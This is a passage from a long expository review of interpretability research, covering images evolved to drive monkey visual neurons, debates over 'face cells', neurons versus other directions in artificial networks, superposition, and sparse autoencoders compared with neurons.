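Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments in the IT of six monkeys, recording either a single neuron or a few neighbouring ones in each. They tested some sites more than once, so the experiments covered fewer than 46 sites. The response to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 experiments, by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the animal. Average changes for the reference pictures ranged from −11 to 9 spikes per second.

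In 24 of 46 experiments, the best synthetic image produced a significantly stronger response than the best reference picture. The reverse was true in one, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. The reference sets contained 108 or 2,550 pictures, so a larger collection might have included pictures that produced stronger responses.

| Site | Natural pictures that drove it well | Evolved image |
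|---|---|---|
| Ri-10 | Monkey torsos and faces | A brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown shape with dark spots |
| Ge-7 | A familiar animal-care worker in a mask and gown | Something resembling that person |
| Ge-17 | Monkey faces | A tan area with two large black dots side by side and a light area below |
| Jo-6 | Various body parts | Something like a mammal's body |
| Y1-14 | Places | Shapes with straight edges |

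None of these images was realistic, and others, such as a small black square, matched no obvious category. Repeated runs at one site gave images that shared some features but were not identical. Ge-7 was the site where a natural picture evoked a stronger response than the evolved image, by about four spikes per second. That picture was a photograph of a whole person, and the evolved image suggests which parts of the person mattered for the response.

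Some images also contained a patch right of centre that always had the same shape. It came from the generator and appeared in simulations too. Ponce and colleagues could identify it because it recurred in unrelated experiments. If the generator added something only alongside certain features, that would be harder to notice.

They checked the method in a seventh monkey's primary visual cortex (V1), where each neuron's preferred orientation can be measured separately with striped patterns. Across six experiments at four sites, the orientations in the evolved images had an average correlation of 0.59 with those preferences, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

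The evolved images also helped predict responses to new photographs. For sites in three monkeys, the researchers used fc6 codes to choose the ten photographs most similar to a site's evolved image, ten of intermediate similarity and the ten least similar. The most similar photographs produced the strongest responses. The test is coarse, but the evolved images evidently contained information about how the neurons respond to ordinary pictures.

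Researchers can use gradients if they first train a model to predict a neuron's firing and then synthesize images for the model. Ponce and colleagues tried this at two sites with a model based on AlexNet's fc6. The model predicted responses to photographs reasonably well, but the images synthesized for it drove the neurons less strongly than the evolved images did, and less strongly than the model had predicted. Later researchers have used more detailed models, called digital twins. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used them to synthesize both the most and the least exciting image for each neuron. Many neurons in V1 and V4, a middle stage of the visual system, respond to most pictures to some degree, so a preferred image shows what raises their firing but not what lowers it.

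### Do images evolved for face cells look like faces?

Several of the same researchers used XDREAM to test what the name "face cell" means. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) measured face selectivity with the same formula as class selectivity, (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are a neuron's mean responses to faces and to other objects after subtracting the background rate. They counted a neuron as face-selective if the value was above 0.5, which means that its mean response to faces is more than three times its mean response to other objects if both means are positive. A neuron can meet this threshold even if a few objects drive it as strongly as faces do.

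The main analysis used 39 images evolved for face neurons in four monkeys and 47 evolved for neurons that responded less to faces than to other objects. The images evolved for face neurons drove those neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One neuron fired at 26 spikes per second above background for human faces, 18 for monkey faces and 64 for its evolved images.

Online participants then judged the images in six experiments. They described each image in one word, chose the best of five category names, decided which of two photographs it resembled more, clicked on its mouth, said whether it contained a face, and rated its "faceness" from 1 to 5, all without being told what to count as a face.

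The generator cannot draw photorealistic faces, which could lower the scores of any face it produced. To control for this, Bardon and colleagues searched for codes that made the generator reproduce photographs of faces as closely as possible.

| Images | Chosen as "face" when that was one of five options | "Yes, there is a face" | Faceness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 97% | 94% | 4.9 |
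| Faces redrawn by the generator | Almost always | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 44% | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for nonface neurons | 27% | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | – | 5% | 1.2 |

Participants saw a face in most of the redrawn photographs but in few of the evolved images, and they disagreed more about where the mouth was in the evolved images. The images for face neurons were slightly more face-like than those for other neurons. The 44% figure is also well above the 20% expected by chance. In the one-word task, the most common description was "monkey", at 14%, compared with about 4% for "face". But photographs of monkey faces received faceness ratings of at least 3, so the "monkey" descriptions don't mean that the images showed convincing monkey faces.

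Bardon and colleagues argue that a neuron tuned to the meaning "face" should respond only to faces. If images that people do not call faces drive it just as strongly, it must be responding to visual features that faces share with some other images. The word "face" then describes the pictures that experimenters first tried rather than the features the neuron prefers.

The name "face cell" has lasted because it often lets people make good predictions about how these neurons respond to ordinary pictures. In the same experiments, the firing of face neurons correlated with people's faceness ratings across 131 natural pictures, at 0.44 on average, and some correlation remained among pictures of nonface objects. The evolved images did not fit this pattern, since they had low faceness but produced very high firing rates.

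### Replies to the argument

The researchers redrew the faces by following gradients towards a known photograph. This shows that the generator can produce a recognizable face, but not that a genetic algorithm with a few thousand noisy measurements would find one. The search might therefore have missed a face that excites the neuron more than the evolved image does. If so, the evolved image isn't the neuron's ideal stimulus, but Bardon and colleagues' argument needs only a nonface image that excites the neuron as much as a face does.

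Another difficulty is that the neurons belonged to monkeys and the judgments came from people. A monkey might see a face where a person does not. Bardon and colleagues acknowledge this and also point out that groups of neurons might represent the category even if single neurons respond to features.

One could accept this result and still call the cells face cells. A cell tuned to features typical of faces could still serve to detect faces, because a monkey rarely sees those features anywhere else. Bardon and colleagues allow for this possibility, and say that testing it would require changing the cells' activity and observing the effect.

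Other recordings support tuning to features:

- *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* swapped parts between faces and found that a single feature, such as the eyes or mouth, dominated most neurons' responses. Combinations of parts added very little.
- *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* used objects in which people see faces, and found that the objects' parts mattered more than their face-like arrangement.
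- *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) found that neurons selective for bodies respond to visual features that bodies share with other objects. It also cites a model that predicted face cells' responses to faces after training only on pictures without faces.

But a fixed list of features may not be enough to describe a face cell. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face-selective neurons in two macaques also responded where the position of a body suggested a face should be, even when something else was there. These responses are false alarms for faces, but they depend on context as well as the features at that spot.

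A face cell's preferences can also change during a single response. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* measured which changes in an image's features most increased each face cell's firing. A cell with one fixed preference should favor the same feature changes for faces as for other objects, but the two sets of preferred changes were uncorrelated. Responses to faces at first followed the same pattern as responses to objects, then switched to a different one about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. Ponce and colleagues' scoring window, from 70 to 200 milliseconds, includes both stages, so an evolved image might score highly without engaging the later, face-specific stage.

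Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that human cells like the Halle Berry cell also use a code based on visual features (*Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*).

Images synthesized for larger groups of neurons look more like faces. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) made images for single voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures, each containing a great many neurons. The images for face-selective regions in humans had clear facial features, particularly eyes and mouths. This fits the suggestion that groups of neurons represent faces better than single neurons do. But the species and the synthesis method also differed, and eyes and mouths are features rather than whole faces.

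### One neuron, two generators

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, tested how much an evolved image depends on the generator. In each experiment, they ran two image searches at once for the same neuron. One used DeePSim, the generator from the 2019 experiments, which tends to produce textures and fragments. The other used BigGAN, which produces realistic objects and does not easily produce anything else. They kept 154 paired experiments from two monkeys.

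For one site in posterior IT, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. The two sets of images drove the site about equally strongly. The curve of the bird's neck resembled the edge of the brown surface, but someone who saw only the BigGAN image might have called this a bird cell.

Wang and Ponce considered two explanations: the neurons might respond to unrelated things, or to a local pattern that both images contained. They estimated which regions of each image best accounted for the firing. The maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site and 0.004 for different sites. Wang and Ponce favor the shared-pattern explanation. The difference is statistically clear, but 0.13 is a weak correlation, so some neurons may still respond to more than one thing.

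The generators also suited different parts of the visual system:

| Area | Successful searches with DeePSim | Successful searches with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

A neuron may therefore have a clear preference even when the search fails, because the generator may be unable to produce its preferred image. In posterior IT, a relatively larger share of the response to BigGAN's images came late, from about 110 milliseconds after the images appeared. A single firing rate for the whole period does not show this difference.

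The brain experiments resemble those on artificial neurons, but the two kinds of neuron behave somewhat differently. When Ponce and colleagues tried XDREAM on CaffeNet, the evolved images often activated neurons more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs, far too many to show a monkey. When Wang and Ponce repeated their paired searches on artificial networks, DeePSim's images activated neurons more strongly than the other generator's in every layer, including the output layer, whereas neurons in posterior IT responded about equally to both. Artificial networks also show a limit of the argument about face cells. AlexNet's "starfish" output neuron responds strongly to fooling images, so it would fail Bardon and colleagues' test, yet the network uses it to classify images as starfish. A neuron can therefore respond to features that are not exclusive to a category and still be the one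 the system uses to recognize that category.

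## Single neurons compared with other directions

In the two-neuron code for teapots and lighthouses, neither neuron detected teapots, but the direction defined by the difference between their activations did. Anyone who synthesizes one image per neuron and then names the neurons assumes that concepts align with individual neurons. But a layer has infinitely many other directions, and if concepts are just as common along those, the choice to examine neurons is arbitrary.

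### Why neurons might be special, and why they need not be

The ReLU is the step that replaces a neuron's negative sum with zero. A layer applies it to each neuron separately, so the result depends on which directions are the neurons' axes. Suppose two neurons receive the sums 3 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 3 and 0. If the layer applied the ReLU along axes rotated by 45° instead, the sums along those axes would be (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41 and (−1 − 3)/√2 = −2.83, and the ReLU would set the second to zero. Rotating the result back to the original axes would give 1 and 1 instead of 3 and 0.

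*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the axes of such a layer a privileged basis. If a feature (a property of the input that the network represents) lies along one neuron's axis, the ReLU can remove weak, unwanted evidence for it without disturbing other features, so training may favour placing features there. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which language models represent words, have no privileged basis. If all the embeddings are multiplied by an invertible matrix, and the weights applied to them by its inverse, the coordinates change but the model behaves exactly as before. This gives no reason to expect a single coordinate of an embedding to be more meaningful than any other direction.

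Even in a layer with a ReLU, nothing forces features onto the axes. The next layer starts by computing weighted sums of the activations, Wa, and its weights can be anything. If Q is a rotation, then

(WQᵀ)(Qa) = Wa,

so a next layer with the weights WQᵀ would get exactly the same sums from the rotated activations as the original layer gets from a. It can read a concept from the direction (0.6, −0.8) as easily as from a single neuron.

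### Random directions by their top images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared neurons with random directions. For a neuron, they collected the images that activated it most. For a random list of weights v, they collected the images with the highest v·a, where a is the list of the layer's activations. They did this with AlexNet and a network that classifies handwritten digits, using images outside the networks' training data.

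The digits that most activated one neuron were zeros, fives and sixes, and Szegedy and colleagues described the neuron as sensitive to a round stroke at the bottom. The digits farthest along one random direction were twos, which they attributed to a loop at the lower left. In both networks, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. They concluded that the space of activations, rather than the individual neurons, contains the semantic information in the higher layers. If that is right, a neuron's preferred image is no more informative than the preferred image of a random mixture of neurons.

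The evidence consists of rows of images that the researchers judged by eye, without a numerical score. Top images can also look coherent mainly because the activations form clusters, since almost any direction then has one cluster at its far end. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that images of the same digit produce similar activations, with twos near (3, 0), fives near (0, 3) and threes near (2, 2). Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), twos score 1.8, fives 2.4 and threes 2.8. The top images are all threes, so this looks like a direction for threes, but fives score 86% as high.

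### Rotating a whole layer

Bau and colleagues tested random directions with the measure from Network Dissection, which compares where a neuron is active with where people have marked a concept. They considered two hypotheses. If most directions correspond to some concept, replacing the neurons with random directions should change which concepts appear but not how many. If training instead aligns concepts with individual neurons, the number of concepts should fall.

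"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) applied a random rotation to the 256 activations of layer conv5 in an AlexNet trained to recognize places. The 256 new axes are random directions that together contain exactly the same information as the neurons. The number of different concepts that matched at least one axis fell by 80%. With partial rotations, larger rotations produced larger drops.

The rotation cannot reduce what a network can do, because the next layer can undo it. The follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, confirmed that a network can learn to undo it. The researchers froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet that classified 50.3% of places correctly and retrained the layers above from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two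 AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet. The number of concepts dropped in both, and by more in the places network, which started with more concepts.

So training produces the alignment even though accuracy doesn't require it. The alignment also seems to depend on how the network is trained. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, left accuracy about the same but substantially reduced the number of concepts. The researchers suspect the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes, but did not test this.

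Random directions are a weak comparison, however. In a layer of 256 neurons, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06. Suppose the best direction for "lamp" combines two neurons with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The first neuron has a cosine of 0.8 with that direction and may well pass as a lamp detector, but almost no random direction will. Rotation would destroy the match even though no single neuron carries the concept. The test therefore shows that concepts lie much closer to single neurons than to random directions, but it doesn't show that concepts align exactly with single neurons.

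### How the two results fit together

Szegedy and colleagues found no difference between neurons and random directions, but Bau and colleagues found a large one. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and co-workers wrote that their experience was broadly consistent with both results. They found random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons. They gave no counts, and they illustrated the point with random directions they had picked by hand because they looked interpretable, so the illustrations show that such directions exist but not how common they are.

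The other two studies differ mainly in what they measured. Top images show only the inputs that activate a direction most strongly, whereas Network Dissection adds up matches and errors over a whole dataset. In the follow-up to Network Dissection, the two measures gave different results for the same direction. After the random rotation, the best direction for "head" had top images that looked highly consistent, but it matched heads less well over the full dataset than a single neuron did.

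The layers also differed, since Szegedy and colleagues wrote about the last layers before the output and Bau and colleagues rotated conv5. Single neurons could stand out from other directions in conv5 and do so less in fc6 and fc7, where Nguyen and colleagues found most of their blended images. Neither study settles this, because Network Dissection needs a map of where in the image each neuron is active, which fully connected layers don't provide.

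Olah and co-workers also tried non-random combinations of neurons. Adding a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics gave a direction whose synthesized image was a black-and-white mosaic. The sum of two meaningful neurons can evidently be meaningful too, but the researchers admitted they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions in general.

### Do separately trained networks learn the same neurons?

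If a layer's axes were arbitrary, two networks trained from different random weights should end up with different axes. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) tested this with four networks based on AlexNet that differed only in their starting weights. Their accuracies on ImageNet ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

The researchers recorded every neuron's activations on the ImageNet validation photographs. For each neuron in one network, they then found the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. Some pairs had correlations close to 1, while other neurons had no close counterpart. When the researchers required one-to-one matches, some pairs had much lower correlations. They suggest that one network may have learned six neurons for faces where the other learned five, which would leave the sixth with an almost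 unrelated partner.

They also tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of the neurons in the other network. A penalty on the weights pushed most of them to zero, so the sum used only a few neurons. The errors in the table are scaled to allow rough comparison between layers.

| Layer | Neurons with no match above a correlation of 0.5 | Prediction error without a penalty | Prediction error with a penalty of 0.001 |
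|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| conv2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 |
| conv3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 |
| conv4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 |
| conv5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

In conv1 and conv2, the penalty barely increased the error. An average of 2.5 neurons was enough to predict a neuron in conv2. For conv1, the researchers preferred a somewhat stronger penalty, which reduced the average to 4.7 neurons but raised the error to 0.235.

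Li and colleagues distinguish three possible outcomes. A neuron with a close match in the other network suggests a local code, since both networks learned the same axis. A neuron that has no close match but can be predicted from a few neurons in the other network suggests a slightly distributed code, in which small groups of neurons cover the same features but divide them up differently. If predicting a neuron had required most of the layer, the code would have been fully distributed. They conclude that conv1 and conv2 use a mixture of local and slightly distributed codes.

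The results for conv3 to conv5 do not support a similar conclusion, because the predictions were poor even without a penalty. The networks may have learned different features in those layers, or the method may have failed. In conv5, the error was lower with the penalty than without it, although a mapping without a penalty could have used the same weights. That suggests a problem in fitting the weights, and Li and colleagues say they do not fully understand the result.

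A correlation of 0.5 is also a lenient standard for a match. If a neuron is an equal mixture of n uncorrelated neurons that vary equally, its correlation with each is 1/√n. A mixture of three would have a correlation of 0.58 with each and would count as matched. The 17% of conv1 neurons without a match is therefore a low estimate of how many axes differ. The 92% without a match in conv4 is hard to explain by small rotations alone.

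Even a perfect match between neurons in two networks doesn't show that either neuron has one meaning, because each could respond to both cats and cars. Li and colleagues mention neurons that respond to both wheels and faces, and propose using their method to find out whether such neurons recur in every network or are accidents of training.

### How many neurons a concept needs

Network Dissection found the best concept for each neuron. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, instead began with a concept and looked for the best combination of neurons. They used the same annotated images, mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each concept, they learned one weight per neuron in a layer and marked the positions where

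Σₖ wₖ · [aₖ > Tₖ] > 0.

The bracket is 1 if neuron k's activation exceeds its threshold Tₖ and 0 otherwise. Tₖ is again set so that 0.5% of activations exceed it. They measured how well the marked area overlapped with the concept on images not used to learn the weights. In a second task, they used the neurons' average activations to classify whether an image contained the concept.

If the fitting works, the best combination of neurons can't do worse than the best single neuron, because it could give all its weight to that neuron, so the size of the improvement is what matters. In the supervised networks tested, combining neurons improved the overlap scores by a factor of about two to four. Networks trained without human labels gained more, about five to six times, which suggests that their codes are more distributed. For a minority of concepts, the learned combination did worse than the best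 neuron, mostly because the fitting failed. Of the 133 such concepts in the conv5 classification task, 103 had 20 or fewer positive examples to learn from.

Fong and Vedaldi tested how many neurons a concept needs by keeping only the neurons with the largest weights and learning new weights for those. They looked for the number of neurons at which performance stopped improving in conv5, which has 256 neurons.

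| Task | Kind of concept | Neurons at which performance levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the area | Materials and parts | 8 |
| Marking the area | Objects | 16 |
| Marking the area | Colours | 128 |
| Classifying the image | Scenes | about 15 |
| Classifying the image | Most other kinds | up to 50 |

These numbers are averages over many concepts, some of which need fewer neurons, and they depend on the task. But in most cases several neurons did better than one, and a small part of the layer was usually enough. The neurons that best matched a concept on their own also tended to receive the largest weights in the combination. This correlation was significant for about 82% of concepts in conv5. So a neuron labeled "dog" is often one part of the network's code for dogs.

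The combinations were also better at finding less typical examples. For many images of dogs, the best single neuron marked none of the dog, often because its activation never reached the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi criticize showing only the images that activate a neuron most, and instead show examples at regular intervals across the full range of scores. For dogs and airplanes, the areas that the combination marked were informative even for most low-scoring examples, while those that the single neuron marked were uninterpretable until much higher in the range.

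Many neurons were the best match for more than one concept. One conv5 neuron was active for the torsos of sheep, cows and horses, which a broader concept such as "torso of a farm animal" might cover. But some sharing was unavoidable, because the study had area labels for 682 concepts and only 256 neurons to match them to.

The same mixture of codes appears in language models. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a study in which Wes Gurnee and co-workers trained classifiers on only k neurons at a time. If a classifier is highly accurate with k = 1, one neuron is enough to identify the feature. The study found single neurons in the middle layers for features such as "this text is Python code", while neurons in the early layers responded to many unrelated phrases.

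### More features than neurons

If a layer has fewer neurons than features, not every feature can have its own neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store the extra features along directions that are not quite perpendicular. A layer with n neurons has at most n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, such as fc6, two random directions have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so one feature would typically disturb the reading of another by less than 2%.

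Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, a network had to store five features of differing importance in two numbers and then recover them with a ReLU.

| How often each feature was absent | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Rarely | The two most important features, on perpendicular directions, and none of the others |
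| 80% of the time | Four features, as two pairs that point in opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | All five features, arranged as a pentagon |

A case with three features shows why the result depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely each feature is present. Place the features at angles of 120° in two neurons:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The activations are the sum of the directions of the features that are present. The two neurons have no ReLU here, so their activations can be negative. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5.

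| Features present | Activations | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only the first feature is present, the sums for the other two are −0.5, and the ReLU sets them to zero. The readings are exact, even though three features share two neurons. When two features are present, each reduces the reading for the other by half, an effect called interference. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the activations are the same as for an empty input.

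Superposition gives a lower average error than dropping a feature when features are rare. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. Without superposition, a model can store two features on perpendicular directions and always report zero for the third. This is wrong by 1 whenever the third feature is present, so the average squared error is p. With superposition, the total squared error is 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are. At p = 0.5, the average error with superposition is 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.5 from dropping a feature. At p = 0.05, two or more features appear together in only 0.7% of inputs, and the average error with superposition is 0.004, compared with 0.05 from dropping a feature.

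Only two of these three directions could coincide with neurons, and because they are 120° apart, no more than one can. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. Elhage and colleagues describe how the ReLU encourages features to align with neurons, while superposition works against this alignment. This would explain why some neurons have one clear meaning and others do not.

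Applying the idea of superposition to a real network requires deciding what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and that it is very unclear what their small networks imply for real ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists superposition among the field's hypotheses in 2026.

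Directions also have limits as units of meaning, because the same direction can have different effects at different strengths. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling up a layer's activations, which leaves their direction unchanged, can switch neurons in later layers on or off. For example, a later neuron that computes ReLU(d − 1.5), where d is the strength of a feature, is inactive at d = 1 and active at d = 2.

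### Why a mixed neuron can get a blended image

Suppose that a neuron's activation is

a = f₁ + 0.8f₂,

where f₁ measures how much of a dog an image shows and f₂ how much of a bathtub. In photographs, dogs and bathtubs never appear together. The highest activation is then 1 for photographs of dogs and 0.8 for photographs of bathtubs, and the top nine photographs may all show dogs.

Activation maximization can combine features in ways that don't occur in photographs. This neuron's preferred image is a blend, like that of the earlier neuron that added its responses to cats and cars. With f₁² + f₂² fixed at 1, the activation peaks at 1.28, where f₁ = 0.78 and f₂ = 0.62. If each feature is instead limited to 1 separately, the activation peaks at 1.8, where both features equal 1. Both blends activate the neuron more strongly than any photograph. Sparsity makes the problem worse, because features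 that rarely appear together interfere least when stored in the same neurons, and blending them gives the least natural images.

The next layer can still separate the dog from the bathtub if a second neuron computes b = f₂, because a − 0.8b then gives the dog feature alone. The blended image accurately shows what maximizes the first neuron, but "dog in a bathtub" is not a concept that the network uses.

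The example shows one possible way to get hybrids like those Nguyen and colleagues found in fc6, such as the yellow dog with a bathtub and the scuba diver with a turtle. It does not prove that those hybrids arose this way. Nobody has shown that CaffeNet represents dogs and bathtubs as separate features that add up in the dog-and-bathtub neuron. That neuron might respond to something dogs and bathtubs share, such as a curved outline, and the image prior may also have influenced the blend.

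### Mixing without a shortage of neurons

A neuron that responds to two features does not show that its layer has more features than neurons. The dog-and-bathtub example has two features and two neurons, so each feature could have had its own neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point and describes work by Lecomte and co-workers on what it calls incidental polysemanticity, in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Because weights are random before training, one neuron may happen to be the best starting point for several features. Training then strengthens all of them in that neuron, and either noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations can keep them there. Lecomte and co-workers established this mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained networks.

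Two features can end up on the same neuron by chance, even when there are many more neurons than features. Suppose each of 100 features is assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so on average about five pairs will share one. Bringing that average below one would take about 5,000 neurons. Real training is not this random, so the calculation only suggests how common such overlaps could be.

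*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) argues that when a neuron responds to a mix of concepts, this undermines assigning one concept to the whole neuron, whatever the cause of the mixing. As evidence, it reports that in the language model GPT-2, the 30% of neurons most active for positive film reviews and the 30% most active for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%. But both sets are film reviews, so many of the shared neurons may respond to what the reviews have in common rather than to unrelated concepts.

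The cause does matter for what researchers should look for instead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* counts features as in superposition only if their directions are not perpendicular and a stated method can recover them from the activations. Recovering more features than the layer has neurons would establish a stronger claim, that the layer has room for all of them. A list of neurons with several labels shows neither the directions of the features nor their number. Li and colleagues propose comparing mixed neurons across networks, which offers a different kind of evidence. If the same wheel-and-face neuron appears in every network regardless of starting weights, chance is an unlikely explanation. If it appears in only one, chance and superposition both remain possible, because networks could also store features in superposition in many equally good arrangements.

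## Learned directions as an alternative to neurons

To find the direction for a concept, Fong and Vedaldi needed images in which people had already marked that concept. If networks store more features than they have neurons, nobody may have thought to label many of those features. Sparse dictionary learning looks for features without labels. It searches for a set of directions that can describe any one activation pattern using only a few of them, in the hope that each direction will stand for one thing. Researchers have compared such directions with neurons in language models and in image classifiers.

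### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to take apart the activations of another network, whose weights stay fixed. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained several on a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. Each activation pattern x is a list of 512 numbers. Training repeats three steps:

1. The encoder measures how strongly each feature in the dictionary is present:
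   fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ),
   where wᵢ is a list of weights for feature i, and b and cᵢ are constants that the autoencoder also learns.
2. The decoder rebuilds the pattern by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:
   x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
3. An optimizer adjusts the weights, directions and constants to reduce the loss
   ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first part of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. The dictionary can contain more features than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation patterns, and mainly studied one with 4,096. A "learned feature" is whatever the autoencoder finds, and the network itself may not represent it.

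The last section's layer, which stores three features in two neurons, shows how the penalty can recover hidden directions. The features lie along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose that exactly one is present at a time, with a strength of 1. A dictionary with these three directions rebuilds every pattern exactly with one active feature, so the penalty for the three patterns is 3λ. A dictionary along the neurons' axes, with directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), also rebuilds them exactly. But two of the patterns then need two active features each, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which raises the total penalty to about 3.7λ. Training therefore favours the three original directions, even though they are not given to the autoencoder.

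If directions could have any length, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without making anything sparser, by making every direction ten times longer and every strength ten times smaller. Researchers therefore usually fix the length at one. Even then, the penalty makes the strengths too low. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the learned strength and λ is the weight of the penalty. This loss is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes newer designs that avoid this underestimation, including one that drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

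### A blind comparison in a language model

Bricken and colleagues first examined a few features that were easy to check. One responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. Of the tokens that activated the feature, 81% were in Arabic script. The share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when it was strongly active. Even if the feature had activated on every Arabic token, its false-alarm rate would be about 0.03%, compared with 0.8% for the candle neuron in the earlier example.

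No single neuron matched the feature. The neuron whose activity correlated most with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Among all the neurons' top 20 examples, only one example contained Arabic script. Someone who studied this model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature.

To find out how typical such features were, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals, drew examples from across them, weak as well as strong, and had him score each interval separately. The score depended on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the feature's effect on the model's output.

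The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about what it represented. The median activation interval of a learned feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Strong activations fitted the explanations better than weak ones.

Tests with a language model, Claude, also favored features over neurons. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron, then used only that explanation to predict its activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for features. Claude also judged which tokens each feature or neuron would make the model more likely to produce next. On this second task, its average accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

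Hoagy Cunningham and co-workers had already reported that sparse autoencoders find features in language models that are easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activations, so their comparison is stronger evidence than one based only on top examples. But one person, an author of the paper, made the human judgments, and the model they studied had a single layer. With only 512 neurons, that model may have been more likely than a large one to store several features in each neuron. The comparison also left out 460 of the 4,096 learned features because they were never or almost never active.

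The features also did not account for everything the layer did. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction made the model's predictions worse by 21% as much as setting the activations to zero. The largest dictionary, with a lower penalty, reduced this to 5.5%, but using it to understand 512 neurons means reading 131,072 features.

### Neurons and directions in an image classifier

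Colin and colleagues made the comparison for a ResNet50, using non-negative matrix factorization instead of a sparse autoencoder. This method puts the activations for many images in a table and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers. One holds the directions, and the other holds how much of each direction every image contains. Without negative numbers, the method can only build each activation pattern by adding directions together, and most images end up using only a few of them.

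The researchers chose 80 neurons from 43 layers and derived one direction from each:

1. They took the 300 photographs that activated the neuron most.
2. They factorized the layer's activations for these photographs into ten directions.
3. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.
4. They ranked 2,900 photographs by this direction. These were the 2,500 that activated the neuron most and the 400 that activated it least.

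People then did the two-query task, choosing which of two photographs belonged with a set of strongly activating ones. Each person did 40 trials, either all on neurons or all on directions. Colin and colleagues recruited 560 people and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed the practice and attention checks.

| Experiment | People analysed | Accuracy for directions | Accuracy for neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
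| Photographs as references | 138 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| The same, with image categories matched as far as possible | 133 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Photographs combined with synthesized images | 122 | 80.0% | 74.1% |

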